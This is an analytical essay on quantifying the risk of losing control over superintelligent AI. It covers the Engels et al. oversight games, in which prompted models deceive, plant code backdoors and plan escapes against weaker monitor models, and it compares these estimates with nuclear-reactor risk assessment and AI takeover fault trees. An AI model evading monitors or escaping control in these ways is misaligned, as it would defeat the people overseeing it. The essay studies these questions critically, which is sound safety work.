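Oversight can instead go through an intermediate system that is 200 points above the first Guard in general intelligence. As a Houdini, this system is 200 points weaker than the final one, so the first Guard beats it with probability 0.76. Once trusted, it replaces the first Guard and is 200 points better at guarding, so it also beats the final Houdini with probability 0.76. Both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58.

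With three steps, each contest has a success probability of 0.82, but the probability of succeeding in all three is only 0.56. With four steps, the overall probability is 0.52. Adding steps makes each contest easier but also adds more contests that can fail, and here two steps give the highest overall probability of success.

This example favours the supervisor, because a domain gap of 0 means that a Guard as intelligent as the final Houdini would be 400 points better at the game and would win 91 per cent of the time. If the domain gap is also 400, equally intelligent players are evenly matched. One step then succeeds with probability 0.09 and two with 0.06, so adding an intermediary lowers the chance of success. Engels and his co-authors proved that a single step is always best in games balanced this way. In games that are very easy for Guards, the best number of steps approaches Δg × ln(10)/400,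 which is 2.3 when Δg is 400 and 8.6 when it is 1,500.

### What the four games predict

To get predictions for their own games, the researchers assumed that every Guard and Houdini lies on the fitted lines and that no player ever reaches a plateau. For each gap, they then chose the number of steps with the best chance of success. At a general gap of 400 points the results were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
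|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate's score of 51.7 per cent is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, although the score makes Debate appear much the safest of the four games. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so a score of 10 per cent reflects at least some skill. The results of Debate and Mafia are therefore hard to compare, and an average over the four games would mean very little.

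Success generally falls as the gap widens. In a summary for an online forum, the researchers put success near zero when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points. In the paper, however, they expect success in Debate to level off at about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

These figures depend heavily on the 400-point gap. By the Elo formula, a player 400 points behind loses about 91 per cent of the time in any game, compared with 76 per cent at 200 points behind and 99 per cent at 800. The measured slopes and starting points do alter the results, but one would expect a failure rate of roughly 90 per cent from a 400-point gap in an evenly balanced game. Nobody knows how many Arena points would separate a superintelligence from its first overseer. Without that number, there is no reason to choose one point on the games' curve of failure rates over another.

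### The constant and the control half-life

The Compton constant appears only at the end of the paper, under future work. Engels and colleagues write that their method could estimate the constant once it had been applied to more realistic settings, such as the training procedures that AI companies use. They describe their work as a "first small step".

The paper mistakenly describes the win probability from its formula as an estimate of the probability that powerful AI will escape. The formula gives the overseer's probability of winning, so the intended estimate must be the complement, 1 − P(success). Taken literally, the sentence would make the Compton constant for Wargames 9.4 per cent instead of 90.6. The paper also gives Compton's limit for the atomic test as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article. Neither error affects the experiments.

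The constant covers a single instance of oversight, and when every instance carries the same risk p, the chance that people still have control shrinks with each one. Engels and his co-authors call the time after which it has fallen to one half the control half-life. Counted in intervals between instances, it is:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the half-life is 69 intervals, and for p = 0.1 it is 6.6. When p is small the half-life is close to 0.69/p, so reducing p tenfold makes it about ten times as long. For an even chance of keeping control through a century of monthly instances, p would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,700. With the failure rate from Wargames, people would probably lose control at the first instance.

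Running the risk less often also lengthens the half-life. If instances came once a year instead of once a month, the half-life would be twelve times as long. Engels and his co-authors suggest that policy and system design could do much to reduce the frequency. This is useful because a government that doesn't know p could still limit how often companies attempt to train a stronger system.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks control of superintelligence is impossible, makes a similar point. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he objected that people would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails. The formula supports him if p stays constant, because control eventually fails however small p is. But if p started at 1 per cent and halved at every instance, the probability of keeping control forever would be about 98 per cent. Methods of oversight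 would then have to improve faster than the systems they oversee, and the results of the four games give no reason to expect that.

### The 90 per cent figure

In May 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that Tegmark said he had carried out calculations similar to Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Other outlets repeated the figure as the result of a calculation, including PC Gamer in *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

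The Guardian paraphrased Tegmark on this point, but he addressed it in his own words in late 2025, when he debated Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* episode. Asked for his p(doom), Tegmark described the paper and said of control: "we found in our most optimistic scenario that it fails 92% of the time". He said that until somebody published a better plan, he would put the probability of losing control at over 90 per cent, provided that companies could go on launching superintelligence without safety rules.

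The first of these statements does not match the published results. At a gap of 400 points, oversight fails 48.3 per cent of the time in Debate, the most favourable of the four games, and 90.6 per cent of the time in Wargames, the least favourable. If Debate is left out because guessing works so well there, the lowest failure rate is 86.5 per cent, in Mafia. A wider gap would raise the failure rate to 92 per cent in some of the games, but the paper does not identify which gap applies to superintelligence.

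The second statement is a degree of belief, and Tegmark can reasonably base it on more than four games. He made it conditional on there being no regulation, a condition The Guardian's sentence omits. Later in the debate he called himself "actually quite optimistic", because he expects both China and the United States to stop anyone from building what they cannot control. The events also differ. The games test whether a monitor loses to an adversary, Tegmark was talking about people losing control, and The Guardian wrote of an existential threat. One could accept every result in the paper and still put the probability of an existential threat well below, or above, 90 per cent.

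### Tegmark's proposal

Tegmark told The Guardian that it was not enough for AI companies to say they felt good about their systems: "They have to calculate the percentage." He expected that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and reached a consensus, this would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

In The Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark explained how such a rule might work. Drug makers have to give regulators figures for side effects, and companies have to calculate the risk of a meltdown before building a reactor. An AI company would likewise have to make "a good quantitative case" that its system would not overthrow the government. The regulator would not need to know how a disaster might happen, since the burden of proof would lie with the company. Nobody could make such a case for superintelligence today, and he would be content to wait twenty years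 for one.

Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and about how the company manages risk, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark answered that those details are a means of meeting a target for the whole aircraft, the number of flight hours between failures, and that companies should be free to meet it however they like. Ball was open to something similar for AI if anyone could state the requirement as a test with an acceptable threshold. He thought the leading companies would probably run such a test without a law requiring it.

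Much of their disagreement is about whether such a test exists. Tegmark pointed to thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects its makers had not foreseen. A trial on a small number of mothers could have revealed the harm before anyone understood the mechanism. This is a good argument for trials when the harm is confined to the participants, but a direct trial of whether people can control a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Experiments on weaker systems, like the four games, are the nearest safe substitute, but they can replace a trial only if their results extrapolate to stronger systems.

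Agreement among companies would also be less informative than it sounds. Experts currently disagree widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of catastrophe from 99.99 per cent (Yampolskiy) to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks). A standard method could bring such estimates closer together only because everyone was making the same assumptions. If all the companies used Arena ratings and the same four games, a flaw in either would shift all their answers in the same direction. Agreement between companies that had used unrelated methods would deserve more weight, just as a second, independent safety argument did in the case of ignition. Still, agreement on a mistaken estimate might be enough to persuade governments to negotiate.

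Tegmark has continued the campaign without relying on the paper. In October 2026 he told the physicist Brian Keating that people should think of superintelligence as a new species, able to maintain itself and make copies. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, says he compared this with how people treat animals. They keep horses because they like them or find them useful, but destroy ants that get in the way. He asked whether humans would still be in charge and, if not, why they should agree to it. His argument is about what might happen after people lose control, and it doesn't help estimate how likely they are to lose it.

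### How far the lines can be extended

The 14 models tested cover a range of 274 Arena points. The main results use a gap of 400 points, which is wider than that range, so at least one of the two systems must fall outside it. At a gap of 1,000 points, most of the chain would be systems that did not exist when the researchers fitted the lines.

The framework allows for skill to level off, but the predictions assume that it never does. This assumption matters a great deal. If Houdinis plateaued first, Guards could catch up and oversight would become easier than predicted, whereas it would become harder if Guards plateaued first.

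In Backdoor Code, the stronger models scored better as Houdini because more of their planted flaws worked. The Guard was no less likely to notice a working flaw when a stronger model had written it, so the rising line for Houdini reflects programming skill and should flatten once nearly every flaw works. After that, Houdinis could improve only by making their flaws harder to detect, and there was no sign of this in the experiment. The 10.0 per cent success rate may therefore be too low. But models much stronger than those of early 2025 might develop a skill at concealment that none of the 14 had.

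Using Arena ratings adds another uncertainty, because they record which answers visitors prefer, and visitors may prefer an answer for its style. Engels and his co-authors consider the ratings a reasonably reliable but imperfect measure of intelligence, and cite a 2025 critique of the rankings. The ratings may be adequate for the models the researchers tested, but their meaning is less clear near superintelligence, where visitors would have to tell brilliant answers from merely excellent ones on subjects they did not understand.

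General intelligence may also not be the right thing to plot. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acted as safety monitors. Their shortfall from the best achievable score had no detectable link with their general capability, but a sample this small could reveal only a large effect.

In all four games the models behaved deceptively because a prompt told them to. A model playing a killer may be a poor guide to a system that training had made deceptive. Engels and his co-authors would have liked to train models to be adversarial, but they could not retrain many of the 14 because those models were proprietary. They also concede that planning an escape in a war game is very different from carrying one out. The Narrator who picks the winner in that game is also a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its verdicts on two players far more intelligent than itself would be unreliable, so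 the Wargames line becomes harder to interpret the further one extends it.

Multiplying the steps together assumes that they are independent. In the example with two steps of 0.76 each, this gives 0.58. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the answer would be 0.76, and if they never both failed, it would be 0.52. The error is modest with two steps but can grow as the chain lengthens. The researchers tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence could make errors compound or cancel.

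A more basic difficulty is that the calculation omits the handover between steps. Catching a Houdini shows that the Guard can detect misbehaviour, but for the chain to continue, that same Houdini must become a trustworthy Guard. Somebody would have to use the Guard's findings to correct the system and then confirm that the correction had worked. None of the four games includes this stage, so the product leaves out its chance of failure, and the true failure rate would clearly be higher.

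The games also assume that someone is overseeing the AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a study of how to track AI's growing role in AI research, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that organisations achieve. A company might have an excellent monitor but leave it switched off because of cost or negligence. An estimate for a real company would have to include that possibility, which has little to do with Elo ratings.

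### Later work on oversight

At least two studies from 2026 refer to the experiments. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception between mismatched models in negotiations, cites the result that success falls below 52 per cent at 400 points. It starts from this gap in capability and examines whether stronger models exploit the limits of their weaker supervisors.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a different quantitative approach, offering a procedure with formal guarantees for supervising an AI agent during use. The procedure draws on conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that typically use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such a guarantee applies to a particular system doing particular work, and holds only as far as its assumptions do. This is much less than Tegmark asks for, but engineers could use the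 procedure now.

The original experiments may be most useful in the same practical way. They suggest looking for oversight methods in which the supervisor starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the adversary does. Designers can use that advice to choose between two methods even if the absolute failure rates are badly wrong, as long as the errors affect both methods similarly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, an earlier paper that Engels and his co-authors cite, proposes a common measure for comparing methods and argues that existing experiments, especially those on debate, do not generalise from one method to another.

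### Why the games do not give a bound

The physicists began their calculation for the atmosphere with the conditions for ignition, and they could check each one. The oversight games don't start from comparable conditions for losing control over AI. A villager's vote for the wrong suspect in Mafia is not itself a step toward losing control, and it is unclear which real events a lost round is supposed to represent. Engels and his co-authors acknowledge this limitation, describing the games as proxies and calling for more realistic ones.

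Oak Ridge could measure the missing fusion rate without exploding a bomb, but until a superintelligence exists, nobody can measure how often an overseer would beat it. Researchers can, however, test the extrapolation over a smaller gap in ratings, because the 2025 lines imply win rates for any later model with an Arena rating. If the lines correctly predicted the results of models a few hundred points stronger than ChatGPT-4o, there would be some reason to trust the method. If they didn't, there would be no good reason to rely on them for a gap of 1,000 points.

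Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could also exaggerate the danger at every doubtful point and still find that the atmosphere would not ignite. A similarly pessimistic calculation in the Elo model assumes that Guards stop improving while Houdinis continue to improve. A Guard 1,000 points behind then wins about 3 games in 1,000, and its chance of winning approaches zero as the gap widens. The resulting upper bound on the Compton constant is practically 1, which anyone could have given without running the games.

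## Fault trees for nuclear reactors, and how their numbers compared with accidents

Reactor engineers in the 1960s had a similar difficulty. They couldn't measure how often large power reactors melt down, because none had. But reactors consist of parts such as pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough to count. Engineers could work out which combinations of failures would melt the fuel, look up how often each part fails, and combine these rates to estimate how often a meltdown would happen. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Power reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), long enough to test PRA's results.

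### From a leaking pipe to a number

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive fragments of split uranium continue to decay. If nothing removes this heat, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) therefore begins with a list of initiating events, which are faults that require the reactor to be shut down and kept cool, such as a leaking pipe or a power cut. The analyst estimates how many times a year each is likely to occur.

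For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard, such as reactor shutdown or emergency cooling, works or fails. Some paths through the tree end with a safe reactor and others with a damaged core.

Whole safety systems fail too rarely to provide good statistics, so analysts calculate their failure probabilities with fault trees. A fault tree starts from a failure such as "no emergency cooling" and works back to the part failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins part failures that must all happen to cause the system failure, and analysts multiply their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate joins part failures when any one of them is enough, and analysts can add their probabilities if they are small.

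Suppose that a certain leak occurs once in 100 years, that either of two pumps can then cool the core, and that each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, then:

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000. The leak would damage the core once in a million years of operation (0.01 × 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables the other pump too. Both pumps might have a bearing from the same faulty batch, or stand in a room that floods. Then:

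P(both fail) = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

The pumps now fail together about 1 time in 1,000, and the leak damages the core about once in 93,000 years. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it as well. A pump of a different design in another room would help more. Engineers call failures from a shared cause common-cause failures. They are hard to quantify because one must estimate how often very different things go wrong together.

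A Level 1 PRA calculates the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of all the paths that lead from an initiating event to core damage. A Level 2 PRA also models the melting fuel and estimates how much radioactivity escapes from the containment, the strong building around the reactor. A Level 3 PRA then takes into account the weather and the people living nearby to estimate deaths, illness and contaminated land.

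### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted such a calculation for political as well as technical reasons. In 1957 it had published an estimate that a very large accident could kill 3,400 people, but it could say only that the probability was exceedingly low. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how opponents of nuclear power seized on the death toll and how the agency tried to estimate the probability of such an accident. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 per year of reactor operation. A second method gave between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion.

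The reactor manufacturers' estimates were no better. General Electric estimated a chance of less than 1 in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense", and outside experts gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One of them, E. P. Epler, had estimated about 1 in 1,000 by including single causes that could disable several parts at once. Wellock notes that a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

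In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to attempt a full PRA. About 60 people worked on it for three years. By the time they finished, Congress had split the AEC, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, gave these estimates for reactors of the kind then in use in the United States:

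| Accident | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |

On these figures, only about 1 core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards. In the others, the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity, the wind would carry it away from people, or people would evacuate in time.

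The team estimated a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident causing 1,000 early deaths among the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. The summary gave the same probability for a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000 people. The comparison became famous, but it counted only early deaths, and most deaths from a severe reactor accident would come from radiation-induced cancers that take years to appear. According to the *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, the study's worst case included 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years.

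There was too little operating experience to establish such low figures. The NRC counted about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three implies only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The calculated rate was 300 times lower than that limit, so almost all the reassurance came from the fault trees and depended on whether the team had drawn them correctly.

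### What the reviewers found

After two years of criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, which the study gave as a factor of five either way. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

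The worst calculation they found concerned common causes. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail together 1 time in a trillion (10⁻¹²), and the team took this as the lower limit. For the upper limit they assumed that in 1 per cent of cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gives 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). They then took the geometric mean:

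√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Nothing justified giving equal weight to the two limits in this way, and the lower limit was absurd because it assumed away the problem under study. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

They preferred an estimate based on a real failure. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, operators had once found a shutdown system inoperable during a test, at a reactor in Germany, which gives a rate of about 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's figure. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but the estimate included whatever shared cause had disabled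 the system, so no one had to guess how often such causes arise.

Fires were another weak point. In March 1975, seven months before the study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables and disabled safety systems that should have been independent. The operators lost the use of eleven valves that kept the pressure low enough for their pumps to add water. Four of these valves kept working for five and a half hours, until their shared tank of compressed air ran out. Rasmussen's team assumed that such valves fail at random, and calculated a 63 per cent chance that these four would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a fair chance of going 500 on the next.

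Some errors made reactors look too dangerous. The fault trees barely accounted for the kind of improvisation by staff that saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Other errors made reactors look too safe. The team studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more, many of which lacked an automatic pump trip that made one type of core melt ten times less likely.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the accidents missing from the trees might add to the risk. Some thought they would increase the total by a small multiple at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that applying the method to such a complex machine could make anyone highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the electricity companies' research institute,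 gave the nuclear industry's opposing view that the study probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

The NRC accepted the review. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. They kept the method, and staff could still use the study's figures to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision.

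### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost part of its cooling water, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced the loss to a relief valve that opened as it should but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. For more than two hours the operators did not realise they were losing water, and they cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core.

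Rasmussen's team had not described this exact accident, and neither of the reactors they studied came from the company that built Three Mile Island. But they had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that conclusion. Regulators at the time paid most attention to the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

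The usual method of licensing had done worse. It required companies to analyse accidents in which one component failed, but this accident involved several failures. According to the President's Commission, the relief valve was not classed as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve was not classed that way because the relief valve was in front of it. A fault tree would have shown both valves in the same path. There had also been a warning in September 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during a similar incident. An NRC inspector raised the matter for about five months without result, then reached two commissioners a week before the accident in Pennsylvania.

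The Three Mile Island accident restored the standing of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because PRA had pointed to the right kind of accident. In a short NRC history that shares the study's title, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the historian Thomas Wellock wrote: "PRA was dead. For two months." Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman thought PRA important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The accident was harder to square with the study's core melt estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in that time.

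The accident also tested the later stages of the calculation. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H Pigford* that earlier studies, including WASH-1400, had suggested far greater core damage and releases of radioactivity than occurred. The analysts seem to have overestimated the consequences in this case, though one accident in which the containment stayed intact cannot establish how often containments hold.

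### Predicted and observed core melts

Two more accidents destroyed the cores of large power reactors. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators had disabled safety systems for a test in April 1986, and a flaw in the control rods made the power surge when they tried to shut the reactor down. At Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid in March 2011, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and switchboards. Three cores melted. Two neighbouring reactors survived with the help of a generator that stood higher up and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Its different design helped in the same way as the different kind of pump in the earlier example.

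Three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years are 1 in 6,700. Counting the five cores separately gives 1 in 4,000, but one wave caused three of those losses, so they are not independent evidence. If core melts occur at random with an expected number λ, the probability of exactly k of them is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

From this we can work out how surprising three or more accidents would be for different core damage frequencies:

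| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |

The second row is the study's estimate and the first is the upper end of its range. The world's record fits poorly with 1 in 20,000 but does not rule it out, and it is easily consistent with a rate within a factor of five of that estimate. This is a respectable result given the reviewers' low opinion of some of the arithmetic. Luck may have contributed, because the reviewers found errors in both directions that could partly have cancelled.

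The lower figures fit the accident record much less well. Many later PRAs of existing plants gave core damage frequencies of a few in 100,000 or less, and makers of new designs have quoted less than 1 in a million. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared such predictions with the record and concluded that it rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even after any reasonable allowance for differences in safety between periods and regions. Another physicist, M. V. Ramana, had explained one likely reason in *Beyond our imagination* (2011), written weeks after Fukushima. As with the two pumps, a single event can disable many safeguards that analysts have treated as separate.

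It is harder to tell whether reactors have become safer over time. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents. At that rate, there would be more than one core melt a decade worldwide, on average. None occurred in the nine years after publication, but the chance of that was about 1 in 3 even if the rate was correct, so it is only slight evidence against their estimate.

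Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette had more events to study because they included smaller accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), they found that the rate of accidents costing more than 20 million dollars had fallen since the 1970s, dropping markedly after Chernobyl. But the largest accidents had become more extreme relative to the rest. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Better management may have prevented many small accidents but done less to prevent the rare large ones, which are what a core damage frequency is supposed to measure.

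### Which reactors to count

The nuclear industry replies that these accidents do not belong in one reference class. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that became unstable at low power and lacked Western-style containment. No Western regulator would have licensed it. Fukushima's reactors dated from the 1970s, and their sea defences were far too low for that coast. Operators everywhere have since changed their equipment and training, so the industry argues that a count of old accidents overstates the risk from a modern plant.

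Part of this is right. Nobody would estimate the safety of a new airliner from crashes in the 1950s, and WASH-1400 never claimed to cover Soviet reactors. The fairest test of its figure is therefore the American record, which includes one core melt in a large commercial reactor of the type studied, in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt by now would have been 22 per cent, so the record hardly refutes the figure. But a rate estimated from a single accident is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Limiting the comparison to these reactors makes it fairer but much less able to show that a prediction is wrong.

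The argument for excluding Fukushima is less convincing. The boiling-water reactor that Rasmussen's team analysed was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and two of the three reactors that melted down in Japan had the same basic General Electric design and type of containment. Few people in the industry would have excluded them before 2011. The sea defences were a local mistake, but the next mistake will presumably be local too, and a PRA is supposed to include local mistakes.

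In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer described this reply as one of several ways experts protect the credibility of risk calculations after an accident. They may argue that the failed plant was not relevant to others, that its operators broke the rules, or that engineers have since corrected the fault. Each argument may be true in a given case, but if experts exclude every accident for such reasons, no accident can count as evidence against the calculations. To avoid this, an analyst would have to name the reference class in advance and keep to it.

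The newest designs have almost no operating record to compare with their calculated core damage frequencies. By the rule of three, the world's roughly 400 power reactors would have to run for about 7,000 years without a core melt to show that the frequency is below 1 in a million per reactor-year.

### Finding weak points and giving absolute numbers

Defenders of PRA answer that critics are testing it on the wrong task. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990) that the probabilities are degrees of belief, which analysts form by combining expert opinion with whatever statistics they have. A core damage frequency then summarizes what engineers know about a plant. On this view, a PRA is most useful for finding weak points and for comparing designs, where shared errors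 largely cancel.

Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves contributed most to the risk of core melt in the pressurised-water reactor they studied. Nobody had regarded the problem as so important. According to Lewis and colleagues, it had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. This improvement did not depend on whether the total probability of core melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The conclusion about small leaks could have been as valuable if the NRC had acted on it.

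But a ranking of designs can be wrong if the fault trees leave out a cause of accidents. Suppose the analysed faults would melt the core of one design once in 100,000 years and the core of another once in 50,000, so the first looks twice as safe. If the analysts left out fires, which would melt the first core once in 10,000 years and the second once in 40,000, the totals are actually about once in 9,000 years and once in 22,000, and the second design is safer. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires contributed negligibly to the risk, but the reviewers were unconvinced. In the NRC's later update, which covered five plants, fires at Peach Bottom were about four times as likely to damage the core as all the internal faults together.

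Downer objects to how the numbers are used outside engineering. Governments and the public treat a figure such as 1 in a million as a fact about the plant, and plan land use, insurance and evacuation as though a meltdown will not happen. The history of WASH-1400 supports his objection. The report and its appendices were nearly a foot thick, but the part most people read was a summary that compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteors.

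The record mostly supports the engineers about weak points and the critics about absolute numbers. PRA found important faults before they caused accidents, though it missed others. Its best-known absolute number was roughly right for core melts, but much lower ones either conflict with experience or are too low for experience to test. The NRC now uses PRA together with engineering judgement, and does not license a reactor on a calculated frequency alone.

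In each of the three accidents, one thing defeated several safeguards at once: a misunderstanding in the control room, a test that required switching them off, or a flood. Researchers now adapting PRA to AI face the same problem, because a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors might cause every safeguard that relied on its good behaviour to fail together.

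## Causal risk models of how control over AI could be lost

An analyst can draw a fault tree without data on past failures, because the tree only shows which failures would have to occur together. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew one for a superintelligence that takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware, and each version designs a more intelligent successor.

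In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions. The first three are that superintelligence is achievable through self-improvement, somebody builds the seed AI, and containment fails. If these held, the AI would have the power to dominate the world. It would use that power to cause a catastrophe only if people had also failed to make its goals safe, it had not developed safe goals by itself, and nothing deterred it. The tree therefore separates losing control from suffering a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed, for the sake of the analysis, that losing control is not catastrophic in itself.

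Barrett and Baum gave the conditions yes or no values instead of probabilities, because they thought that proper estimates would take much more research. They were also unsure of the tree's logic, and labelled one gate "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before the system starts to improve itself: safe goals, goals that stay the same through each redesign, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. The gate is an AND if any one of these is enough to keep the goals safe, since all four would have to fail before the goals became unsafe. If the system needs all four, a single failure is enough and the gate is an OR.

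The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose that each measure fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

AND: 0.3⁴ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

OR: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, or 76 per cent

A reactor engineer can tell from the plant's design whether one pump can cool the core alone, but nobody has a comparable design for safe goals.

### A six-premise argument

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such a chain is by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He was concerned with AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy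 and persuasion. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
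| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is closest to an irrecoverable loss of control, and its probability is nearly the same as that of the catastrophe. The estimate includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If somebody can, the probability of disempowerment rises to 5.4 per cent ÷ 0.65, or about 8 per cent. The fourth row would probably also count as loss of control under the European Code's wider definition.

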